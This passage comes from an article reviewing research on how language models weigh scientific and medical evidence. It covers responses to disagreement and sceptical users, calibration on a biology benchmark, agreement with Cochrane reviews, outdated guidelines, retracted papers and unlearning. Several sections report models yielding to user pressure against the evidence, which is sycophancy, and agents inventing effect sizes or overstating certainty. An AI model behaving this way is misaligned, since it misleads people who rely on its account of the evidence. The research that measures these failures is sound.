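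Reversals also depended on how reliable the other assistant was said to be. Adding that it might be wrong cut Claude Sonnet 4's reversals from 7.8% to 1.4% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 13.6% to 9.2%, while mentioning a good track record made reversals more common. A sensible person would respond in roughly the same way, which makes the label effect harder to call a bias. If a model gives its answer a 90% probability and an independent source that is right 90% of the time disagrees, the model should fall to 50%, because the two cancel out on the log-odds scale. If the source is right only 70% of the time, the model should fall only to about 79%.

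The assistant in this experiment always contradicted the model, whereas real reviewers disagree selectively. It was right only when the model was wrong, which was between 10% and 17% of the time. Suppose instead that two independent readers are each right on 90 of 100 questions. They will disagree on about 18, and each will be right on about half of those, so a is about 50% among the disputed answers. The model then gains if it reverses wrong answers more often than right ones. Anyone applying the break-even rule should therefore measure a on the answers that a reviewer disputes, because overall accuracy can make the threshold look far too high.

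Open questions similarly lower the required ratio, which is only 1.5 for a model that is right 60% of the time. But Tang and Lin left out questions whose answer was "maybe", so their results don't show how selective models are when the evidence is unclear. Also, nobody can count the correct reversals on a question that is still open.

An instruction to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change helped three older models when another assistant disagreed without giving an argument. The number of correct answers they changed to wrong ones fell from 171 to 76, while corrections rose slightly, from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the other assistant gave an argument. Claude Sonnet 4 then switched to a wrong answer 20.2% of the time with the instruction and 24.7% without it, and the newer models showed no significant change. The test with arguments is more realistic, because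 scientists who disagree usually give reasons.

### When users doubt settled science

People often reveal their own view when they ask a question. A common worry is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user. On settled science, a sycophantic model could retreat to saying that both sides have a point. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* looked for this in 135,000 responses about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models.

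In single exchanges about climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the consensus with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one, rather than retreating from it. A user who was only worried had almost no effect. When a separate model compared pairs of Llama's answers, it picked the one given to the sceptic as more assertive 63.6% of the time, so the shift was more than a few stock phrases. Mistral 7B barely reacted. Its internal activity also differed much less clearly between sceptical and neutral prompts than that of the other two models, and the study suggests that it seemed steady because it barely detected the user's scepticism.

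The user's doubt contained no evidence in either direction, so the model had no reason to become more certain, even though the consensus is right. On an open question, the same habit of insisting more firmly when questioned could turn a weak majority view into a firm one.

The habit wasn't dependable either. Llama's rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker when the user was sceptical. Over five turns of growing scepticism about climate change, it stated basic facts less firmly but corrected myths more firmly, so its average hardly moved. (The five-turn test used few questions, and all three models are small.)

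### When users dispute the evidence in front of the model

Users can also reject evidence that is already in the prompt. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 open models on 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments, whose authors rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to give the same rating as the assessment. The prompt contained either the claim alone or the claim with a summary of the evidence, the remaining research gaps, or the assessment authors' explanation of their rating. The user was either neutral or pushed for the rating farthest from the correct one.

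When the user was neutral and the prompt gave only the claim, Mistral 7B matched the authors' rating 52.9% of the time. This fell to 4.3% when the user said that several researchers considered the evidence limited. The table shows how these rates changed as the prompt included more of the assessment.

| Model, with user citing researchers | Claim only | Plus evidence | Plus research gaps | Plus explanation of rating |
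|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 38.1% | 35.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.4% | 26.6% | 29.2% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.3% | 24.0% | 19.4% | 49.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.9% | 16.6% | 11.7% | 47.3% |

The recovery in the last column is less impressive than it looks, because the explanation normally names the rating and a model could copy it. Even so, Llama and Gemma got about half of the ratings wrong. Always answering "high" would have scored 53.9%. A model that gives nearly everyone the same answer will also pass a test of resistance to pressure, which may explain why Gemma 3 270M scored 54.2% both with and without pressure, while the larger versions with 1 and 4 billion parameters fell to zero.

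The wording of the prompts makes it hard to tell whether a model was persuaded or just obeyed. Each pushy message ended by asking the model to rate the claim "accordingly", so some models may have followed that instruction without changing their assessment. When a model has only the claim to go on, a report of what several researchers think also counts as weak evidence, but it is hardly enough to justify moving to the opposite end of the scale.

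The third column matters most for open questions. Adding an account of what scientists don't yet know made Llama and Gemma more likely to give in to the user. Any fair summary of an open question has to include such gaps, so a user with a strong opinion may sway a model most easily when the evidence is described most carefully.

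## Do models weigh evidence at its true strength?

The experiments in the last section mostly kept the evidence fixed and changed a number, a label or a user's opinion. Researchers can instead vary the evidence, giving a model new results one at a time and checking whether its probability estimate moves by the right amount.

### Measuring evidence in decibans

A result's weight of evidence is the change it makes to the log-odds of a hypothesis. This change equals the logarithm of the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good measured it in decibans:

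weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(Bayes factor) = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Suppose a model gives a hypothesis 40%, reads a new result and moves to 70%. The odds rise from 0.67 to 2.33, a factor of 3.5, so the model has given the result a weight of 10 × log₁₀(3.5) = 5.4 decibans. If the result deserved only 2 decibans, the model should have stopped at about 51%. Three decibans roughly double the odds, ten multiply them by ten, and negative weights lower them. (One unit of the natural log-odds in earlier sections is about 4.34 decibans.)

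### A test built from biological data

Igoe and colleagues built a test of this kind called EDB-Bio, with 96,000 hypotheses for training models and 6,000 for testing them, split equally among three fields. In the first field, each hypothesis is that a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells. In the second, it is that a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow, which laboratories check by disabling the gene with the editing tool CRISPR. In the third, it is that a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

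For each hypothesis, the data include the result of an experiment that tested it directly. That result is hidden from the model, which receives up to 16 other results, some closely related and some irrelevant, and gives the probability that the hidden result supported the hypothesis.

One hypothesis was that the drug belumosudil lowers the activity of a gene called SGMS2 in a line of bowel cancer cells. Of the seven results shown, two found that the drug raised the gene's activity in other cells, and the rest found no clear effect. A model trained by Igoe and colleagues gave the hypothesis a 20% chance of being true. The hidden experiment found that the drug raised the gene's activity in the bowel cancer cells too, so the hypothesis was false.

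The researchers measured discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen true hypothesis a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.752 and GPT-5.6 Sol 0.737, so both ranked hypotheses fairly well. But their Brier scores were 0.277 and 0.288, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time.

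### Why the probabilities were too low

Igoe and colleagues call these models underconfident, meaning that their probabilities were too low on average, rather than too close to 50%. The probabilities may be too low partly because the researchers chose the hypotheses so that half are true, and the sample prompts they published don't mention this. In the unselected data, only about 9% of the drug measurements show a significant change, and only 9.7% of the pairs of genes and cell lines show that the cells need the gene.

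A model that knows how rare such findings are might sensibly start at 9.7%, which is 9.7 decibans below 50%. It would then answer 9.7% on a hypothesis that deserves 50% in the balanced test, because it would be applying sound knowledge of biology to an unusual sample. The differences between fields fit this explanation. Claude Opus 5 had a respectable Brier score of 0.202 on the catalogue of genetic associations, which consists largely of positive findings, compared with 0.338 on drugs and 0.292 on gene editing.

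When the researchers told the models to start from 50%, the models' calibration improved modestly but their ranking got worse. So either the missing information isn't the whole explanation, or the models are bad at using it.

A simple correction worked better. The researchers multiplied each model's log-odds by one number and added another. They chose both numbers using hypotheses whose outcomes they knew, then applied them to the rest. Claude Opus 5's Brier score fell to 0.200 and GPT-5.6 Sol's to 0.206. Most of the models' apparent poor judgement came from how they scaled their probabilities. But the correction requires known outcomes from the same field, which may not exist for an open question.

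### Overreacting from a low starting point

A model whose probabilities are too low can still overreact to individual results, because its starting probability and the size of its update can be wrong independently. Suppose the correct starting probability for a hypothesis is 50%, and a new result is worth 3 decibans, which should raise it to 67%. A model that starts at 10% and treats the result as worth 6 decibans ends at about 31%, which is still much too low even though the model gave the result twice its proper weight in decibans.

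To measure the size of the steps alone, Igoe and colleagues sorted each model's updates into five groups, from the largest falls to the largest rises. They compared the odds that a hypothesis was true after the updates in each group with the odds after updates close to zero, among cases where the model had started from a similar belief. They then fitted a line:

actual change in log-odds = β × change the model made

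A slope β of 1 means the updates are the right size on average. If the real change averages only 4 decibans when the model updates by 8, β is 0.5 and the model is overreacting.

All the models had a β below 1. The open model Qwen3, answering without reasoning, had the lowest at 0.13, and its updates were about eight times too large. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fell between 0.13 and 0.89, the value for the best model the researchers trained.

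The method overstates the problem for models that answer in text, because it counts random variation in their answers as a reaction to evidence. Such a model may give 40% and then 50% for the same question. The calculation also leaves out updates of zero, so the value of 0.89 excludes the 68% of results after which that model did not change its probability.

On average, supporting results raised the models' probabilities, opposing results lowered them and inconclusive results had little effect. After seeing all 16 results, the models had moved towards the right answer by between 1.4 decibans (Claude Opus 5) and 4.4 decibans (Qwen3 without reasoning). Qwen3 also had the worst Brier score, so a model that responds strongly to evidence isn't necessarily responding well.

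Models were less good at judging which results mattered most. Biologists had ranked the kinds of evidence by relevance. By their ranking, every model gave too much weight on the genetic data to findings about the same variant and a different trait, compared with findings about the same gene and the same trait. The biologists' ranking could be wrong here, but in principle it could be checked against the hidden outcomes.

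### The order of the results

A model should give the same probability whatever order the results come in. To test this, the researchers placed one strong supporting result first, fourth, seventh or tenth in a list with nine neutral results. They subtracted the average log-odds for the three later positions from the log-odds when the strong result came first.

The order of the evidence had no clear effect on GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 gave the strong result 0.27 decibans less weight when it came first, which is less than two percentage points for a belief near 50%. Qwen3 without reasoning gave the strong result 0.69 decibans more weight when it came first. Reasoning before answering lowered this difference by about half a deciban, both in Qwen3 and in a trained version of it. At least for the strongest models, these effects are small compared with the anchoring on numbers described in the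 previous section.

A related test paired a supporting result with an invented result of equal size in the opposite direction. The weight a model gives the pair should equal the sum of the weights it gives each result alone. GPT-5.6 Sol was off by 0.26 decibans, Claude Opus 5 by 1.55 and Qwen3 without reasoning by 7.54. An error of 7.54 decibans makes the odds nearly six times too high or too low.

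### What training repaired

Igoe and colleagues then trained three versions of Qwen3, which they call Ibis0. Two answer in text, one with reasoning and one without, and were rewarded based on the Brier score. The third, the classifier, outputs a number directly and was trained with another strictly proper scoring rule. In the table, the calibration gap is the average distance from perfect calibration. The last column shows how much more weight a model gave a strong result when it came first.

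| Model | Brier score | AUROC | Calibration gap | Brier score after rescaling | Extra weight when first (decibans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.661 | 0.310 | 0.232 | +0.69 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.704 | 0.270 | 0.215 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.737 | 0.260 | 0.206 | −0.03 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.752 | 0.239 | 0.200 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.773 | 0.032 | 0.192 | +0.18 |
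| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.733 | 0.033 | 0.206 | −0.27 |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.820 | 0.066 | 0.171 | +1.01 |

Training nearly closed the calibration gap and also improved the ranking, but the rescaled scores suggest that much of the gain came from fixing the scale. With the two-number correction, Claude Opus 5 almost matches the Ibis0 version without reasoning, and only the classifier is still clearly better.

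A good Brier score didn't guarantee sensible updates either. The classifier had the best score, but its β was only 0.41 and it was the most sensitive to order. Someone who picks a model by its Brier score could choose one whose answer depends on which study it reads first.

Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. It kept between 58% and 86% of the improvement in calibration, but almost none of the improvement in discrimination. Its Brier scores in the unfamiliar field were 0.254 for drugs, 0.234 for gene editing and 0.299 for genetic associations, so it beat a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25, only on gene editing. On genetic associations, it did much worse than Claude Opus 5 had done without special training. The researchers acknowledge that the calibration may have transferred because half the hypotheses are true in all three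 fields. If the classifier had learned to rely on that proportion, its estimates would be worse in a field with a different share of true hypotheses.

### Choosing the next experiment

Better probabilities should help a scientist decide what to test next. In another part of the study, a model saw a hypothesis and 16 possible experiments with hidden results, and had to choose the one that would tell it most. The researchers measured uncertainty in bits:

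H(p) = −p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Uncertainty is 1 bit when a belief is at 50% and falls to zero at certainty. The expected information gain of an experiment is the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the result. If an experiment is equally likely to move a belief of 50% to 80% or to 20%, the gain is 0.28 bits. If it can only move the belief to 55% or 45%, the gain is less than 0.01 bits.

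The researchers first asked various models which experiment to run. They then estimated the information gain from each candidate experiment. A separately trained simulator generated one supportive and one unsupportive result for each candidate, and the Ibis0 classifier estimated how likely each result was and what its judgement would be after seeing that result. The experiments chosen by this calculation removed 0.155 bits of uncertainty on average, compared with at most 0.062 for any model that chose directly and 0.023 for random choice. The claim that Ibis0 gets about 2.5 times as much information from an experiment as the best frontier model comes from this comparison.

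The comparison favours Ibis0 because the same classifier measured the information gained. The calculation selects experiments expected to change the classifier's probabilities, and the classifier changes them too much in response to evidence. The probability given to the right answer is a measure closer to what a scientist wants. By that measure, the calculation needed 30% to 40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly better than asking Claude Opus 5. An Ibis0 model asked directly chose no better than the other models, so calibrated probabilities helped only when they were used in the calculation.

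### Taking weak studies at face value

The results in EDB-Bio are tidy records with effect sizes and significance levels, but medical evidence usually comes as papers, some of them bad. In a systematic review, researchers deal with this by collecting the studies on a question, judging their quality and combining the results.

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models reach the same conclusions as systematic reviews when given the same studies. Its test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks how an outcome with one treatment compares with the outcome with another. The model can answer that it is higher, lower or the same, that the effect is uncertain, or that the data are insufficient. It receives the full text or abstract of each relevant study.

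The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers 62.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 matched them 60.4% of the time. Models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because they tended to pick a definite answer that looked plausible. They were more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain. Extra training on medical text didn't help and often made models perform worse. A prompt that told models to summarise each study's design and population and grade its evidence didn't help either.

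Polzak and colleagues conclude that models lack scepticism towards weak studies. Their most striking evidence is that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the review, and only 41% when none did. But part of that gap comes from how they measured agreement. They had DeepSeek V3 answer the question from each study alone, so in the 92% group the model had already given the right answer from every study.

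A review can also disagree with all of its studies for reasons unrelated to their quality. Suppose three equally large trials each find a benefit 1.3 standard errors above zero. None is significant on its own (p = 0.19), but the pooled benefit is 2.25 standard errors above zero, which is significant (p = 0.02). A model that reads the trials one by one and answers "no difference" has failed to combine their results, which doesn't show that it lacks scepticism. Models' poor results on uncertain effects better support Polzak and colleagues' conclusion. All of these comparisons treat the reviewers' verdict as the standard, but experts sometimes reject a Cochrane verdict, as in the dispute over the amyloid antibodies.

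### Do newer models do better?

The models tested in MedEvidence are now old. Later studies used different tests, so they can't show how much scores on MedEvidence have risen, but several looked for the same weakness.

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) gave models the abstracts of systematic reviews. GPT-5 classified the quality of the evidence correctly 38.8% of the time, only slightly more often than the much smaller GPT-4o mini (32.1%). It was good at confirming effects but persistently weak when the right answer was that there was no evidence.

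Difficulty reading individual papers is probably not what stops models from weighing evidence accurately. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found that GPT-5 models were indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from individual cancer papers, although they still needed to improve at criticising methods and spotting contradictions.

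*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder task, in which models have to find the studies themselves. The researchers took the questions from Cochrane reviews published after the models' knowledge cutoffs. They also blocked access to the reviews and anything published after them, because models otherwise tended to look up the answer. They split each model's conclusion into single facts and compared these with the review. The F1 score is high only if the review supports most of the model's facts and the model covers most of the review's.

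The best of the eight systems in the main experiment scored 0.337 out of 1. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a different set of reviews, which looks like progress but is still far below the 0.95 that the reviews' own conclusions score. The measure is strict because it counts a true statement against a model if the review doesn't mention it, so a score of 0.411 doesn't mean that the other 59% was false. Two doctors also agreed on only 69% of the judgements about whether a review supported a fact.

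Jung and colleagues read the logs of 20 attempts and found that 18 went wrong while combining the evidence, for example by overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" findings or by inventing effect sizes. Only six had problems finding or choosing sources.

### Refusing to choose

The opposite failure also occurs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts*, gave eight models 3,602 questions, each with a few abstracts. The findings in each set either agreed, differed only because the studies used different conditions, truly conflicted, or didn't address the question. For the true conflicts, two reviewers had kept only questions on which they thought one conclusion was clearly better supported, for example because a randomised trial contradicted a preliminary laboratory result.

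On those conflicts, the models reached the reviewers' conclusion between 4% and 34% of the time, even when the prompt told them that the evidence conflicted and that they should choose. In an automated analysis, 69% of the failures came from refusing to commit to a main conclusion. The stronger models more often committed to a conclusion that had some support but wasn't the one the reviewers preferred.

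Some of those refusals may have been reasonable. One question asked how the hormone ANP is related to renin, an enzyme that helps control blood pressure. Some studies in rats reported that ANP stimulates renin, while others reported that it inhibits renin, and the reviewers chose inhibition. A model that has only the abstracts can fairly answer that the studies disagree, though the answer would be more useful with a probability.

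A single habit could make models both too willing to commit, as in MedEvidence, and too reluctant. A model that treats every study as equally strong will accept a weak finding when nothing contradicts it, and will treat the evidence as evenly balanced when a weak study contradicts a strong one. The format matters too, since MedEvidence asked for one of five fixed answers and Zhang and colleagues let models write freely. Nobody has directly tested whether this habit explains both errors. One could do so by giving models the same pair of conflicting findings several times, changing only the size and design of each study, and measuring in decibans how much their judgements change.

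Models were much better at noticing that evidence was missing altogether. When the abstracts didn't address the question, most of the models in the study said so more than 95% of the time. (Two related models from Google managed only 53% to 56%.)

### Diet, supplements and everyday treatments

That difference matters for the questions people ask about food, supplements and home treatments. Some evidence usually exists, but the studies may be small, short or badly controlled. An honest answer is often that nobody knows yet, and models seem less likely to give that answer when the evidence is weak than when there is none.

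Direct measurements are scarce. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a *BMJ Open* study of five popular chatbots. According to epocrates, experts rated 30% of the answers somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where 22% and 26% of answers had problems, so more than half of the answers on the other topics combined must have had problems. The chatbots answered with high confidence and rarely refused, even when a question implied an unsafe or unproven treatment.

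We can infer little about ordinary use from these figures. CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the researchers designed the questions to push chatbots towards misinformation or bad advice. Many of the questions also had a single correct answer that agreed with the scientific consensus. The study therefore shows that chatbots sometimes fail on settled questions when the wording pushes them towards a wrong answer. It doesn't measure how often they admit ignorance on unsettled questions, because a chatbot can refuse to answer without explaining that the evidence is thin.

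Jung and colleagues come closer, since they compare answers with Cochrane reviews, many of which conclude that the evidence is uncertain. They put 268 questions to three services that the public and doctors already use, and did not block access to the reviews. At least one claim contradicted the review in 56% of answers from Google AI Overview, 59% from Google AI Mode and 51% from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians. Some of these contradictions may concern minor details, and the questions cover all of medicine rather than everyday health.

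A better test would ask, in ordinary words, questions on which reviewers rated the evidence as very uncertain, and count how often the answers convey that uncertainty. It should also include questions with strong evidence, or a chatbot could pass by calling the evidence uncertain every time. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) partly does this by grading models on the certainty and harms they report as well as on their conclusions, although physicians haven't finished reviewing its scoring rules.

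### Why counting papers misleads

Some AI search tools answer a yes-or-no question by showing what share of the papers they found say yes. Statisticians call this vote counting. It gives every paper the same weight and can be wrong in either direction, even though it looks neutral.

Suppose six small studies report that a supplement improves sleep and one large trial finds no benefit. By count, the studies favour the supplement six to one. Small studies are noisy and often poorly controlled, so let each have a 60% chance of a positive result if the supplement works and a 40% chance if it doesn't. Each positive result then adds 10 × log₁₀(60/40) = 1.8 decibans. Let the large trial have a 5% chance of finding no benefit if the supplement works and a 90% chance if it doesn't, which makes its result worth −12.6 decibans. The total is about −2 decibans, which lowers the probability that the supplement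 works from 50% to 39%.

Even that overstates the case for the supplement. If journals publish small studies only when they are positive, a published small study will be positive whether or not the supplement works. The six papers then provide no evidence about whether it works, and the large trial alone lowers the belief that it does to about 5%.

Vote counting can also hide a real effect, because many trials are too small to detect a modest benefit. Suppose a treatment works, but each trial has only a 30% chance of showing a significant benefit. Out of 20 trials, we would expect six to show one and 14 not to, and a tool that counts votes would report that most research finds no effect. More trials of the same size would only make this wrong conclusion look more certain. If the treatment didn't work, though, each trial would have only about a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit.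 Each positive trial is therefore worth +10.8 decibans and each negative one only −1.4. The total is about +45 decibans, which is overwhelming evidence that the treatment works, provided that all 20 trials were sound and none went unpublished.

A model that reads the papers could in principle do better than a count of the studies on each side, because it can see each study's size and methods. If it weights every study equally anyway, its summary will repeat the count's errors in more persuasive prose. Users can ask for the size and design of the best study on each side, and for the pooled effect with its margin of error. Pooling addresses the low statistical power of small trials, but it can't include unpublished studies.

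## Do models keep up when experts change their minds?

*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of experts changing their minds. In 2021, Spanish cancer specialists did not formally recommend skipping surgery when a rectal tumour seemed to have disappeared after other treatment (a complete response). Their guideline reserved this approach, called watch-and-wait, for clinical trials and individually selected patients. By 2025, they advised doctors to present it as an option to patients with a well-documented complete response, because outcomes are comparable to those after surgery.

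To keep up with such a change, a model has to state the current recommendation, identify it as a replacement for an older one, and apply it in its advice. A model may do only some of these. For example, it might state that watch-and-wait is now acceptable but still suggest it only within clinical trials.

### Answers that match an outdated verdict

*Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) tested whether models give the current verdict on medical questions where Cochrane reviewers had changed theirs. Its dataset, MedChangeQA, has 512 such questions, about a third of those the reviewers had considered more than once. Each verdict is "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". The models were given only the question, so they had to answer from memory.

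| Model | Released | Answers matching the outdated verdict |
|---|---|---|
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | August 2023 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | February 2024 | 37.1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 39.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | September 2024 | 35.4% |
| OLMo 2 13B | November 2024 | 32.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 40.6% |
| Mistral 24B | January 2025 | 38.7% |

These rates are less telling than they look, because a model that picked one of the three verdicts at random would match the outdated one 33% of the time. On a combined measure of accuracy, six of the eight models agreed slightly better with the old verdicts than with the new ones. Their scores against the new verdicts were about what guessing would give. The results are therefore good evidence that these models didn't know the current conclusions, but only weak evidence that they had learned the outdated ones.

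A model's general leaning towards one answer also affects the rate. "Not enough information" was the old verdict on 237 questions but the new verdict on only 160. A model that always gave that answer would match the outdated verdict 46% of the time and the current one 31% of the time. A model that always answered "supported" would match them 30% and 43% of the time, respectively. A model with no information about the reviews would therefore look out of date if it leaned towards "not enough information" and up to date if it leaned towards "supported".

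Few of the changes were complete reversals. For the 237 questions, new evidence made a definite verdict possible. Another 160 went from a definite verdict to "not enough information", and only 115 switched between "supported" and "refuted".

### Why older conclusions might persist

Vladika and colleagues suggest that older reviews influence models more because they appear more often in the training text. A review from 2005 has had more time to spread through websites, news stories and later papers. To check this, they counted how often the reviews' titles appear in OLMo 2's public training text. The average count fell almost steadily from older to newer reviews.

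Some answers fit this explanation. Cochrane reviewers concluded in 2014 that probiotics prevent a severe bowel disease in premature babies, but in 2023 they called for more large trials. Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited the 2014 review.

There is still little evidence for the explanation. The researchers searched the training text of only one model, OLMo 2, which gave the fewest outdated answers of the eight. Cochrane often keeps the same title when it updates a review, so counting titles can't reliably distinguish the old version from the new one. A more direct test would count the passages repeating the old conclusion and those repeating the new one for each question, then check whether the ratio predicts outdated answers.

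### Remembering which advice applied when

TempoMed-Bench, a test by Guan and colleagues, has 721 multiple-choice questions built from pairs of guideline versions. Each question names a guideline and its year. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible answers that match neither, and "I don't know".

GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two alternatives together only 2.9%. If its errors had been random, the two alternatives would have attracted twice as many answers as the outdated option. The outdated option instead attracted five times as many, which is clearer evidence of outdated knowledge than MedChangeQA provides. (Part of the difference may arise because experts once wrote the outdated option, while a language model invented the alternatives.)

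The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation correct. Models' accuracy dropped to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on which one was tested.

In a further test, models had to say whether they agreed with the old recommendation and with the new one as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Their answers should switch in the year of the revision. GPT-5's did so in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 1.8%. In most other cases, the answers changed back and forth without a clear pattern. The standard is strict, because all 54 answers have to be right, but the results suggest that asking these models to answer as of a past year, such as 2015, is unreliable.

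### Carrying a revision through

Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, studied how well models turn new evidence into new advice. Their test, ChronoEvo, has 1,709 revised recommendations from 308 guideline updates. In the main experiment, a model was given the old recommendation and the relevant evidence from the new guideline, so it had to write the updated recommendation but didn't have to remember or find anything.

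GPT-5 then judged whether each answer reflected the direction of the change (recognition), whether it was clinically correct, and whether it included every clinically important part of the revision (full incorporation). The table shows seven of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognition | Clinically correct | Full incorporation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.4% | 74.0% | 50.7% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% |
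| Qwen3 32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% |
| Phi-4 | 93.9% | 84.6% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% |

The gap between recognition and full incorporation was 20 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 26 to 37 points for the open models. Larger models generally gave better answers than smaller ones from the same family, but their gap wasn't significantly smaller.

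Recognition was easy because the prompt asked the model to update the recommendation, which strongly implied that something had changed. GPT-5.6 Sol's 98.0% recognition rate therefore doesn't show that it would notice a revision unprompted. Full incorporation was much harder, partly because the prompt also asked for a concise answer. Qwen3 4B did worse on longer recommendations, which have more parts to leave out. Of every hundred answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 were incomplete, but at least 14 of those were still clinically correct.

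Incomplete answers can still be dangerous. Two doctors checked 300 answers, including extra examples of some kinds of revision. They found that 144 did not fully incorporate the change and judged 61 of those clinically incorrect. The doctors rated 52% of the answers complete, while GPT-5 had rated 57% complete.

### Why replacements and changes in strength are hard

The watch-and-wait revision illustrates the difficulty because it changed how firmly doctors should offer the treatment and to whom, but not the treatment itself. A model can misstate the new guideline in ways that would still sound up to date to a patient. It might write that watch-and-wait "may be considered for selected patients", which is closer to the new guideline but keeps the caution of 2021. It might also write that patients who respond well can avoid surgery, which omits the requirement of a well-documented complete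 response.

Zeng and colleagues broke down the results by type of revision only for Qwen3 4B, a small model. When the strength or certainty of a recommendation had changed, 10.7% of the model's answers still gave outdated guidance, compared with 3.0% when a new recommendation had been added. Part of this difference is to be expected, because a new recommendation usually replaces no older advice.

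When experts replaced one recommendation with another, the model recognised the change 94.5% of the time but fully incorporated it only 41.1% of the time. When they withdrew a recommendation without replacing it, the model fully incorporated the change 72.0% of the time. Both kinds of revision require the model to drop the old advice, but a replacement also requires it to state the new advice in full. However, there were only 73 replacements, and the differences among the 12 types of revision could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

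The researchers also tried telling Qwen3 4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. The share of answers that kept outdated guidance fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. This small gain makes sense because 41.5% of the original answers were incomplete, but only 5.9% kept outdated guidance. Most failures were omissions or errors in the new advice, which an instruction to discard the old advice doesn't address.

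### Retracted and falsified claims

A retraction withdraws a paper outright, so models ought to learn of it more easily than of a subtle revision. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile articles retracted before October 2023. The models had no web access, but their knowledge cutoffs were at least nine months after that. In 82% to 88% of cases, they answered that the article had not been retracted.

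All three models identified the same 14 retractions, when fewer than one would be expected by chance, so they had learned something about those articles. But the reasons they gave were often wrong. False alarms were rare, at about 0.1% of usable answers about articles that remained in good standing.

Training text often lacks corrections to published errors. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, estimates that peS2o, a public collection of academic papers for training models, includes about 12,200 retracted papers. In a sample of 145, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. An AI model did the reading for this study, and a human checked only a few examples.

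A model may doubt a retracted paper's claim without knowing about the retraction, and the claim may be true despite the retraction. Among the papers that Gracia matched, the retraction notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27% and plagiarism, which has no bearing on whether a finding is correct, for 11%.

Many false claims are never retracted. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. A large replication in 2016 found little support for it, but the earlier papers remain in the literature. Chauhan warns that an AI system searching only those papers would find a coherent, positive story. This search is hypothetical, but it shows why checking a list of retractions isn't enough.

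### Can training remove a claim?

Some researchers have tried to delete such claims by unlearning, which is extra training that makes a model less likely to give particular answers. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on claims from computer science, medicine and retracted papers. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims. If training on one set removes a claim, the model should also do worse on the other set.

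For the retracted papers, one method cut OLMo 3 7B's rate of exactly correct answers from 88% to 45% on the first set, but only from 85% to 78% on the second. Paul and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress answers to the questions used in training without removing the claim itself. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but training the same model on the second set lowered its score on the first from 88% to 55%. Another method made Llama 3 8B forget both sets, but also lowered its score on a test of general knowledge from 65% to 51%.

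Completely removing a retracted finding from a model would also have a drawback, because the model could accept the finding again if given the paper. For scientific work, a model that retains both the finding and the reason to disbelieve it would be better.

### Does search solve the problem?

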